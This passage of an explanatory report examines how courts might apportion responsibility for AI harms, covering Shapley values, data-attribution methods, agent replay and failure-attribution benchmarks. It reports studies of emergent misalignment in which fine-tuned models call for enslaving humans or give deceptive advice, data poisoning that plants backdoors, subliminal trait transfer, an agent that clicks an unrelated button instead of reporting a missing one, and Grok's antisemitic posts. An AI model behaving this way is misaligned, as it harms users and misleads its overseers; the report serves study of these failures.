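- 0.12 appears only when the faults of the fine-tuner and the clinic are both present.
- 0.20 appears only when the faults of the fine-tuner and the caregiver are both present.
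- 0.40 appears only when all four faults are present.

Dividing each part equally among the faults it requires gives the Shapley values. The developer, for example, gets its own 0.04 and a quarter of the last 0.40, for a total of 0.14. Nine-tenths of the risk comes from combinations, so nearly the whole result depends on the rule that faults share joint effects equally. Testing could measure those effects but could not justify splitting them equally.

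Epidemiologists face the same problem. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) considers a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In the earlier study it uses, the cancer risk was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, smoking was a but-for cause of about 85% of the cancers in workers with both exposures and asbestos of about 79%, so the two shares add up to 164%.

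Luo and colleagues estimate that between 67% and 79% of these cancers required both exposures. If smoking and asbestos share responsibility equally whenever both played a part, smoking gets 51.77%, asbestos gets 45.57%, and the worker's background risk gets the remaining 2.66%. These shares are also the Shapley values. Under a rule that treats negligent asbestos exposure as more blameworthy, asbestos gets 56% to 57%. Under a rule weighted against smoking, smoking gets 61% to 62%, and under another, the worker's background vulnerability gets 37%. All four rules use the same cancer rates, and Luo and colleagues do not try to settle how a court should choose among the rules.

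### Weighted shares in court

Ferey and Dehez let a court make that choice openly by giving the parties different weights when it divides a joint effect. They hold that no party should pay less than the damage it would have caused alone, or more than the damage its participation added, and they apply the same limits to groups of parties.

In the dosing case, these limits allow the developer's share to be anywhere from 5% to 55%, the fine-tuner's from 5% to 95%, the clinic's from 0 to 65% and the caregiver's from 0 to 75%. A court that thought the caregiver blameless could set the caregiver's weight to zero. With equal weights for the others, the developer would bear 21.7%, the fine-tuner 54.2% and the clinic 24.2%. The court could reach this result without disputing any figure in the table, including the large fall in risk that a better question would have brought.

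Ferey and Dehez find the same reasoning in *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an English Court of Appeal case. Mrs Webb, whose leg was already weak from childhood polio, tripped on a badly maintained forecourt belonging to her employer, the bank. Doctors at a hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court valued the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank solely responsible for the first amount and assigned 25% of the second to the bank and 75% to the trust. The bank's total came to about £81,947. An unweighted Shapley value would have divided the second amount equally, bringing the bank's total to about £109,949.

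The court's order matches a weighted Shapley value, but that is weak evidence that judges reason this way. Ferey and Dehez derive the weights from the judges' own percentages, and they show that in cases of successive injury like this one, any division within their limits matches some set of weights. The formula would have fitted equally well if the judges had split the second amount 40–60 or 10–90.

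Mrs Webb's case was also easier than the dosing error because the court could value each injury separately. Ferey and Dehez compare their method with the Restatement's procedure for apportioning damages, which first separates the parts of a loss that different people caused, then assigns percentages of responsibility within each part. The overdose is a single injury, so the first step does not divide the $100,000. The table divides the risk of that injury, and a court would have to decide that shares of risk are a fair basis for dividing the money.

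### Who counts as one party

Shapley values also depend on how many parties there are. Suppose the same fine-tuned model had been produced by two companies, one writing the training examples and the other running the training. If care by either company would have preserved the pharmacist advice, the harm requires both to be at fault, and their combined share is 51.7%, compared with 37.5% for a single fine-tuner. If either company's fault alone would have removed the advice, their combined share is 23.3%.

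Mergers have a similar effect. As separate companies, the developer and the fine-tuner together bear 55% of the loss. If the developer does its own fine-tuning and a court treats the two faults as one, the developer's share is 46.7%. The caregiver's share then rises from 25% to 29.2% because of a corporate arrangement the caregiver knew nothing about.

This matters for AI because companies can choose how to divide the work. Counting each fault separately and then adding up each company's faults would prevent a merger from changing the result. But it would not settle what counts as one fault. Removing the pharmacist advice could count as one decision, or as two, first to write short examples and then not to test the results.

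### A responsibility formula for AI agents

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a simpler measure for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. They define a party's causal contribution, κ (kappa), as the drop in the probability of harm when someone removes or neutralises that party's decisions and leaves other conditions the same where possible:

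κ = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, without that party's decisions)

A party's responsibility is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if it could not. All the responsibilities must add up to one, so any left over goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards, certification or compensation schemes.

In the dosing case, κ is the fall in risk from correcting one fault, so it is 0.44 for D, 0.76 for F, 0.52 for S and 0.60 for U. If every party could have foreseen the harm and no responsibility is left for institutions, the shares are about 19.0% for D, 32.8% for F, 22.4% for S and 25.9% for U. These are close to the Shapley shares, but calculating them requires only five of the 16 rows, which is much less work if each row requires many reruns of a real system.

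However, the definition leaves the baseline unclear. Neutralising the caregiver's decisions could mean substituting a careful question, but removing them could mean asking no question, which raises the caregiver's κ to 0.80 and their share to 31.7%. Hu and colleagues specify that the change should preserve the party's role, which favours the careful question.

Foreseeability creates a more serious problem because it is all-or-nothing. Hu and colleagues think users can foresee a harm only if someone has told them about the risk, and the clinic's chatbot gave no warning, so the caregiver's responsibility drops to zero. The other three might divide the whole loss in proportion to κ, with 25.6% for the developer, 44.2% for the fine-tuner and 30.2% for the clinic. Or they might keep their original shares and leave 25.9% to institutions. The formula allows both because it defines the institutional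 share as whatever remains and gives no separate way to calculate it. The second option could leave the patient with $25,900 in losses that no defendant has to pay.

The measure fails altogether when a harm is overdetermined. Neutralising either the maximum-dose fine-tune or the manipulative prompt alone leaves the risk unchanged, so both parties have a κ of zero and all the responsibility passes to institutions. Hu and colleagues include a rule against evading responsibility, but it protects the patient only when κ is above zero. The Shapley value gives each party half of the responsibility. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) proposes it as a benchmark for dividing damages in such cases.

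Hu and colleagues also want to record different kinds of responsibility, such as legal, moral and professional, in a "responsibility tensor", a three-dimensional table with an entry for each party, harm and kind of responsibility. People in the field choose a weight for each kind to suit the setting, and the weighted average gives a party's overall responsibility. The clinic might score highly on professional responsibility because it switched off a safety check. Giving that kind more weight would then raise the clinic's overall figure, but its κ would still be 0.52. The overall figure is also supposed to be proportional to κ, and nothing in the definitions ensures that the two calculations agree.

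The experiments in the paper do not measure κ. Hu and colleagues trained monitors to read the record of an agent's steps and predict whether the task was about to fail. On four benchmarks, including web browsing and customer service, the monitors did much better than chance. In the browsing tests, one warning sign was a badly aimed search query, after which the estimated risk of failure was 0.51. Hu and colleagues attribute the query to the search skill's developer, who they say failed to set proper limits. But they did not rerun the task with those limits in place, so the developer's contribution to that risk is unknown.

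## Tracing a behaviour to training data or to a fine-tune

The dosing table used invented risks. To replace them with measurements, testers would need to know how the chatbot would have answered if the developer or the fine-tuner had trained it on different data.

Data attribution is the attempt to estimate this. Researchers first choose a number to explain, such as the probability that the chatbot tells the caregiver to ask a pharmacist. They then define the effect of a set of training examples as:

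effect = f(all the data) − f(all the data except that set)

Here f is the value of the chosen number in a model trained on the data in brackets. This is the but-for test applied to training data. The direct way to apply it is to retrain the model without the set, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that doing so for each example in turn typically takes too much computation. A fine-tune on 6,000 examples would require 6,000 more training runs, and each run for a base model would take far more computation than a fine-tuning run.

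### Influence functions

Influence functions, which come from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate the effect without retraining. Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. The method asks how the output would change if one example counted slightly more in training, then extrapolates from that small change to leaving the example out. The formula, as given by Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, multiplies three parts:

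influence = − (output gradient) × (inverse Hessian) × (training-loss gradient)

A gradient lists how fast some quantity changes as each of the model's weights changes. The calculation is easiest to follow from right to left:

1. The training-loss gradient shows how a change in each weight would affect the model's error on the example.
2. The Hessian describes how sharply the total training error curves as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, with the minus sign, gives the distance the weights would move if the example counted for more. They move a long way where the total error is nearly flat and very little where it curves steeply.
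3. The output gradient converts that movement into a change in the output.

A toy model has a single weight, which it gives as the dose in answer to every question. Training chooses the weight that minimises half the sum of the squared differences from the doses in the examples, which is the average of those doses. If the examples are 10, 10, 10 and 30 mg, the model answers 15 mg. For the 30 mg example, the training-loss gradient is 15 − 30 = −15, the Hessian is 4 (1 for each example) and the output gradient is 1. The influence is −1 × 1/4 × −15 = 3.75, so leaving the example out should lower the dose by 3.75 mg. The actual fall is 5 mg, since the other three examples average 10 mg. The approximation works well when each example is a small part of the data. With 99 examples of 10 mg and one of 30 mg, the estimated fall is 0.198 mg and the actual fall is 0.2 mg.

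The formula is hard to compute for a large model because the Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights. A model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries. The formula also assumes that training stopped exactly where the total error was lowest, which is rarely true of large neural networks. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights using an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats the model's layers separately and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices.

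Two other methods avoid the full Hessian. Datamodels, from 2022, are simple equations that predict a model's output from which examples were included in its training. Researchers fit them by training many models on random subsets of the data, which takes a lot of compute. TRAK, from 2023, needs only a few trained models. It approximates each model's output as a linear function of its weights, randomly compresses the gradients, and uses them to estimate each training example's effect.

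### How accurate the estimates are

The usual test of these methods is the linear datamodeling score, which compares their predictions with real retraining:

1. Remove a random 1% of the training data, and repeat this to get many slightly different datasets.
2. Train a model on each dataset and record the output of interest.
3. Use the attribution method to predict the same outputs without training.
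4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and the real outputs.

A score of 1 means that the method ranked the retrained models correctly, and 0 means that its ranking was no better than chance. Because the score depends only on the ranking, a method could overstate every effect tenfold and still score 1. A high score is therefore not enough for a court that wants to know how much a dataset contributed.

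*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) introduced a new method and showed how poor the older estimates could be. Existing methods scored about 0.25 on a small image classifier and did no better than guessing on a fine-tune of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights. MAGIC scored 0.96 and 0.97 on the same two models, and its predictions were also about the right size.

MAGIC calculates the influence function exactly. It works backwards through the training run, adding up how each example's weighting affected the final output through every update. But it still predicts the effect of removing data by extrapolating from a small change in weighting, so its accuracy falls as more data is removed, and the decline is noticeable at 20%. A claim against a fine-tuner may concern its entire dataset, which is far more than the method can reliably extrapolate to.

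Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, and conventional attribution predicts how a newly trained model would behave on average. MAGIC holds the starting weights and the order of the data fixed, and predicts how the specific model would have behaved with different training data. That is closer to the legal question, because one particular chatbot hurt the patient. But MAGIC requires a precise record of the original training run, which only the company that trained the model is likely to have.

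Explaining one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For the image classifier, that meant 15 minutes on one processor. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer to explain a single output, but their computation hardly increases with the number of outputs, whereas MAGIC's increases in proportion. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to extend the approach to many outputs. An investigator with one harmful answer and a modest fine-tune could probably use MAGIC as it is. Tracing the answer to a large developer's pretraining data would be much harder, because it would take several times the computation of the entire pretraining run.

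Evidence about other methods on language models is mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually changing the training data. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), an old keyword-search formula finds relevant training examples better than gradient methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the desired claim. Opposing experts in a lawsuit would have that incentive. A judge could reduce the risk by making both sides agree on a method before running it.

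Tracing a behaviour to training data is also harder when one company fine-tunes a model that another developed, because a standard influence function covers only one stage of training. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the calculation back from the fine-tuned model to the pretraining data. In principle, this could let investigators compare the influence of both companies' data. However, errors in the EK-FAC approximation carry over to the estimate, and checking it would mean retraining the base model.

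### Comparing a model before and after a fine-tune

The effect of a whole fine-tune is much easier to measure than the effect of a single training example, because the base model usually still exists. Testers can ask the base model and the fine-tuned model the same questions and compare their answers. This comparison doesn't require a Hessian, and it works however much data the fine-tune used.

This comparison uses "no fine-tune" as the baseline. To use a careful fine-tune instead, as in the dosing table, testers can train the base model on corrected examples in one extra run.

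The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in many others. Betley and colleagues, who discovered it in 2025, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. They then asked the fine-tuned and original models eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as calling for humans to be enslaved, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

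Betley and colleagues also trained two control models, one on secure code and the other on the same flawed code, but with the user requesting it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The second control is especially useful for assigning responsibility because it rules out the flawed code alone as the explanation and shows that the effect depended on giving flawed code to someone who had not asked for it.

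Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they wrote 6,000 questions with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o misaligned, and the correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than the obvious ones, and they are harder for a fine-tuner to find by reading through its data.

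Wang and colleagues also tested one of the developer's safeguards, using a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad examples misaligned this version about as much as the ordinary one, so it would be hard to prove that more safety training of the same kind would have prevented the harm. But when they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers, on OpenAI's o3-mini, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned. The safeguard's value therefore depended on how the next party trained the model.

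### Which examples were responsible

Paulo and colleagues used influence scores to find out which examples cause emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. It then gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. They scored every example, removed a fifth of the data in different ways, and retrained the model 12 times for each version:

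| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | almost unchanged |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

The scores were clearly informative, since removing the top-ranked examples reduced misalignment and removing the bottom-ranked ones increased it. But removing the most influential fifth of the bad advice still left the model nearly as misaligned as before.

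This seems to be because the examples were largely interchangeable. A random 5% of them produced about the full rate of misalignment. If 20 suppliers had each sold the fine-tuner 5% of the data, with a similar mix of examples, any one supplier's examples could have misaligned the model on their own, yet removing them would have made almost no difference. As with the two fires, none of the 20 would be a but-for cause, and an attribution method that accurately predicts the effect of removing one supplier's data would attribute almost none of the misalignment to any of them.

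A training example's influence also depends partly on the base model that learns from it. When Paulo and colleagues used influence scores to choose which examples to remove from OLMo's training data, scores calculated on other models generally worked less well than OLMo's own. For career and education advice, some pairs of models had negatively correlated scores, whereas separate runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85.

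### The same data in two base models

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how much the base model matters. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets, with the same settings each time, and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice, on subjects outside the training data. A score of 0 means that the fine-tune changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that the bad behaviour became as frequent as possible. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers. These are the average results for two of the models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama:

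| Base model | Fine-tuned on good answers | Fine-tuned on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | close to 0 | 0.079 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | close to 0 | 0.306 |

Suppose a company fine-tuned Llama on the harmful answers and someone was hurt. Meta could argue that with good answers the score would have been close to 0, so the fine-tuner is responsible for all 0.306. The fine-tuner could argue that with Gemma the same data would have produced only 0.079, so the other 0.227 comes from Llama. Both comparisons are correct, but the two shares add up to 0.533, which is more than the total of 0.306.

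The 0.227 is an interaction between the base model and the data. It does not occur with Llama and good data, or with Gemma and harmful data, so it cannot be attributed to either company alone. Splitting it equally, as the Shapley value does, would attribute about 63% of the total to the data and 37% to the base model.

These figures are uncertain because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so part of the gap between the two models could be due to chance. Two other models in the study differ even more, but the reasons are unclear. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, but it also lost some of its general ability, which can make answers look misaligned. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001, possibly because the training method hardly reached large parts of its unusual architecture.

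Gemma-4 is also a questionable baseline for judging Meta's conduct. Meta released Llama-3.3 in December 2024, before Betley and colleagues had published their discovery and 16 months before Gemma-4 came out. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals, but Meta could hardly have tested for an effect that nobody had described. Meta may therefore bear little fault for the score, even if Llama contributed heavily to it.

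Researchers only partly understand what in a base model allows fine-tuning to make it misaligned. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to characters, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening that pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. They suggest that a model learns such characters in pretraining and that bad examples in fine-tuning then bring them out. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traces such patterns to web documents in a public pretraining dataset. On this account, the model learns the character from the developer's data and adopts it because of the fine-tuner's data.

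Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found signs that both the base model and the fine-tuning data contribute. They could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how harmful a model's answers would be after fine-tuning from its internal responses to the questions beforehand. The scores on each question also varied with the harmful dataset used, whereas they would have been nearly the same if the base model alone determined the result.

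In a controlled experiment reported in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language, so they could vary the pretraining as well as the fine-tune. For a task the model found hard, a larger share of misaligned examples in pretraining made the later misalignment spread further. But misalignment also spread further from tasks the model had learned well. A developer can therefore increase the damage done by someone else's bad fine-tune just by building a more capable model, which complicates blaming developers for the base model's contribution.

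### Data that acts only in combination

Interactions also occur within a single dataset. Wang and colleagues varied the proportions of good and bad examples in datasets of 6,000. Bad health advice caused misalignment once it made up 25% of the data, and insecure code did so at 75%. Two suppliers of insecure code could each stay below the threshold but exceed it together, as in Halpern's example of companies whose pollution kills the fish in a river only when combined. Testing each supplier's data separately would show an effect of about zero, so adding the two results would predict no harm.

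Clean training data can help cause a harmful behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the same poisoned examples can have little effect by themselves but create a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger) when someone adds clean examples that contrast with them. A supplier of the clean data could therefore be a but-for cause of the harm without having supplied anything wrong. The finding also limits what a company can prove by testing a dataset alone and finding it safe.

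Screening examples one at a time has similar limits. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., Anthropic, October 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A fine-tuner that screened its data may have taken reasonable care, but the screening does not prove that the data was harmless.

The causal chain is longer if another company's model wrote the training examples. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even when their content has nothing to do with the trait. According to *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), the size of the effect depends jointly on the trait, the task and the model, and one model tested did not show it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that teacher and student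 need not share starting weights, pretraining data or even an architecture. Earlier experiments had suggested that they had to start from the same weights, which would have limited the problem to closely related models.

Askin and colleagues separated the teacher's effect from that of the data. When they kept the teacher fixed and changed the data, the student inherited a different amount of misalignment, but the teacher determined where it was strongest. A lawyer could use this to argue that the teacher's developer and the company that chose the data made distinct contributions. But without the teacher there would have been no misalignment to pass on, so the two contributions still cannot simply be added.

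### What a court could take from the estimates

A before-and-after comparison is the strongest evidence these methods offer. If the clinic's chatbot recommends a pharmacist in 90% of answers without the fine-tune, 88% with a careful fine-tune and 5% with the actual one, the fine-tuner could not plausibly deny that its training removed the advice. Both sides' experts could repeat the test if the court had access to the models and the training data.

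Influence scores for individual examples are better suited to directing an investigation. An expert could use them to find a few hundred suspicious examples among many thousands, then retrain the model without those examples. If the parties can afford that retraining, its result should count for more than the scores. If they cannot, as with most base models, the court would be relying on scores whose accuracy nobody has checked for that model.

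Even an accurate estimate attributes an output to data, whereas liability depends on what people decided about data, training and release. In the dosing case, the fine-tuner's short answers might all be medically correct. Attribution might show that the shortest had the most influence on the missing pharmacist advice, but writing a short answer is not careless. The careless decision, if there was one, was to release the model without checking what else the training had changed, and tracing the output to training examples cannot identify that decision.

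Fault also depends on how easily the problem could have been fixed. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o to nearly normal behaviour by training it on a few hundred good examples, some on an unrelated subject. A company that knew of the problem and did not make that small effort would seem more at fault than one whose model nobody knew how to repair, even if the influence scores for their data were identical.

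## Rerunning a deployed system to find which layer failed

Training data can help explain what the developer and the fine-tuner contributed to the dosing error, but not what the clinic contributed by switching off the dose check or the caregiver by leaving out the kidney disease. To measure all four contributions in the same way, investigators would have to rerun the whole chatbot with different layers changed. Engineers call such a change an ablation, and they call restarting a recorded episode from a chosen point a replay.

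### The procedure

An investigation of the dosing error would have five steps:

1. **Preserve the system.** Save the exact base model and fine-tune, the system prompt, the tools and their settings, and the full log, including what each tool returned. Companies update and retire models often, so the chatbot that gave the dose may no longer exist by the time the patient finds a lawyer.
2. **Choose a baseline for each layer.** Decide what careful conduct would have looked like, such as a dose check that was switched on or a question that mentioned the kidney disease.
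3. **Choose a restart point.** It must come before the layer under test has had any effect. Here that means restarting from the caregiver's question.
4. **Repeat.** Run the original and the changed version many times, because the chatbot's answers vary from run to run.
5. **Change layers in combination.** Correcting one fault at a time would miss the causes of an overdetermined harm.

An experiment can't reproduce the caregiver's original reaction, because the caregiver now knows how the episode ended. Testers would have to assume a reaction, ask other caregivers what they would have done, or have another AI model play the part. The choice of stand-in can change the results. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested ways of detecting when a customer-service agent had failed. When they changed which model played the customer,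 the score of a detector that used the conversation's text fell from 0.81 to 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

Investigators need to choose the restart point more carefully when the system can act on the world. Suppose an AI agent deletes a patient's allergy record and later writes a dangerous prescription. If investigators restart it after the deletion but edit its log to show that it deleted nothing, they create a situation that could never have occurred, because the record is still missing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) explain in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that to measure the full effect of such a mistake, investigators need to restart before it or correct both the log and the world.

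An agent that failed once may succeed on a second try with nothing changed. If an investigator corrects a step and the rerun succeeds, that may therefore be only weak evidence that the step caused the failure. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) controls for this with a placebo. It restarts the agent from the same step with its original action, and subtracts the success rate of those runs from the success rate with the corrected action.

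### One episode or a rate of harm

The patient's lawyer and a regulator would need different experiments, because their questions can have different answers. The lawyer wants to know whether this overdose would have happened without, say, the fine-tune. Ideally, an expert would repeat the original conversation with the same random draws, changing only the fine-tune. A regulator wants to know whether the fine-tune raises the rate of overdoses, which requires a sample of many patients' conversations and new random draws.

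If nobody recorded the random draws, the lawyer's expert can still use rates of harm to calculate a minimum probability of causation, as with the fine-tune earlier. Suppose the expert runs the original conversation 50 times with the dose check off and 50 times with it on. At the risks in the table of combinations, about 40 runs with the check off and 14 with it on would end in harm, a difference of 26. The chance that switching off the check was a but-for cause of the overdose is therefore at least 26 in 40, or 65%.

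An expert often can't exactly repeat a run of a model hosted on its developer's servers. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that the output of these models varies even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. One reason is that rounding errors depend on how many requests the servers are processing together. A private copy that handles one request at a time, with a fixed random seed, does repeat exactly, but for most commercial models an expert could get one only with the developer's cooperation. Without one, *Causal Agent Replay* recommends reporting how often the rerun takes the same actions as the original.

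Even a perfect copy of the files may not reproduce what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and restarted it from each. They used a fixed script in place of the AI model, and the environment's tools failed at random. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the position of the random-number generator. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. An expert who gets the same result from five copies of the clinic's chatbot has therefore not shown that they behave as the original did.

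The final grade was the same in all of these runs, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames an event in an agent's history to report how closely the replay matched the original. None of the earlier replay methods they reviewed included such a report.

Some episodes cannot be reconstructed. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tried to reconstruct 94 recorded runs of a coding agent and succeeded with 70. The other 24 could not be reconstructed because they had printed values that change from run to run. The researchers could drop those runs and choose substitutes, but a court cannot replace the accident it has to judge.

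### How many runs it takes

The number of runs depends mostly on how rare the harm is. To compare a version of the system that causes harm at rate p with one that causes it at rate q, testers need roughly this many runs of each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For the dose check, p is 0.80 and q is 0.28, so about 11 runs of each version are enough.

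Most commercial systems cause harm far less often than that. Telling a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 2,000 takes about 47,000 runs of each version. Testing all 16 combinations of the four faults on that scale would take about 750,000 runs, which would cost $7,500 at one cent per conversation but over $2 million at $3 per long agent task. Someone must also decide whether each run was harmful.

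Those 47,000 runs would only be enough to show that the two rates differ. A plaintiff would need even more runs to show a doubling of risk, which American courts look for in toxic-substance cases.

Investigators can reduce the number of runs they need by starting from the conversation that led to the harm. A chatbot that gives a dangerous dose once in 1,000 ordinary conversations might do so in half the replays of that conversation. The comparison then takes dozens of runs instead of tens of thousands, though it doesn't measure the rate for other patients. Where exact replay is possible, investigators can also use the same random draws in both versions to remove differences due to chance.

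### Locating the agent and the step that failed

Much of the research on replay concerns AI agents. A failed run may contain dozens of steps by several agents, and developers want to know which step to fix. If different companies supplied the agents, the answer could also point to a responsible company. Hu and colleagues propose keeping a list of which party built or maintains each component for this purpose.

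*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for the problem. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent 84 hours reading the logs and marking the "decisive error" in each, meaning a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If there were several, they chose the earliest.

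This resembles the but-for test, but the experts judged what would have happened by reading, without rerunning the systems. The definition also assumes that after the correction, every later action is adjusted to be correct, so almost any early mistake meets the definition. In the dosing case, that would mean asking whether the patient would have been safe if the developer and everyone after it had been careful.

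Later work has used newer models and different kinds of labels. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tried newer models on Who&When. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with complete logs and working copies of the systems. In, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had three experts independently mark every step that they thought had helped cause each of 289 failures. These are the main results:

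| Study | How far the experts agreed | Best accuracy of AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels | Agent 53.5%, step 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Same labels | Short logs: agent 66.7%, step 52.4%. Long logs: agent 82.1%, step 39.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect | Agent 66.7%, step 33.3% |
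| In and colleagues | All three marked the same step in 16.2% of cases, and only one did in 56.1% | Scored by ranking, so not comparable |

AI judges have improved a lot since 2025, but they still miss the labelled step in about half of the short logs and most of the long ones. They do better with complete records. In Chen and colleagues' tests, judges given only what the agents wrote found the right step 17% of the time. Complete logs, which also included the instructions and information the agents had received, raised this to 30%, and letting the judge rerun the system raised it to 33%. A patient who has only a copy of the conversation is in a similar position to the judges given only what the agents wrote.

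Some of the errors come from the labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. In one case, a supervising agent told a web-browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. If two companies had supplied these agents, a label naming only one of them would have been arbitrary.

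The rules for labelling also contain judgments about responsibility, so a court could not treat the resulting labels as neutral technical findings. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues blame a later agent if its job was to catch the error and it failed. In the dosing case, the first rule points to the developer, and the second points to the clinic, which had switched off the tool that should have caught the dose.

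Rerunning the agent gives a better test of whether a step mattered. Shen and colleagues restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs, and measured its chance of success from each. They then calculated a share of responsibility for every step:

share of a step = (chance of success before it − chance after it) / chance at the start

The shares for a failed run add up to one. On average, the researchers needed 331 restarts per run to find where the chance of success fell.

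Four AI judges had also read these runs and named the first mistake, giving 162 labels. At 66% of the labelled steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall, and only seven labels named the step with the largest fall. A human expert did little better, since the chance of success did not fall at five of the ten expert-marked steps that the researchers tested. An expert witness who has only read the log may therefore confidently blame a step that made no difference.

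Shen and colleagues' shares add up to one, but they don't divide damages fairly because they depend on the order of events. Each step gets the change that occurred when it was added to the steps before it. In the dosing case, the developer acted first, then the fine-tuner, the clinic and the caregiver. Adding their faults in that order raises the risk by 0.04, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.60, so the caregiver's share would be 75%, compared with 25% under the Shapley value. The method does suit its intended purpose of deciding when an agent should give up and start again.

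Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failed runs of a customer-service agent and found only 66 in which some action made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent stopped while the task was still achievable. By convention, the label for such a failure goes near the end of the run, so a rule that always blamed the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests. On the failures that replay could confirm, the same rule did little better than chance. High accuracy on a benchmark may therefore reflect where the labels usually fall.

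It is also possible to find a way to prevent a failure without finding its cause. Canale and Soulis asked 13 AI models to repair 62 failed runs by replacing one action in each. The best, xAI's Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the placebo. The researchers point out that an effective repair need not be at the step where things first went wrong. In the dosing case, a phone call from the clinic that evening might have saved the patient, but that does not mean the clinic was at fault for not calling.

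### Grok's antisemitic posts

Companies have used some or all of these methods to explain several public incidents. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI investigated the incident itself and published an explanation on 12 July. It had run ablations on Grok's instructions and concluded that three lines were responsible. These were instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI said that an update had activated outdated code for 16 hours and that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

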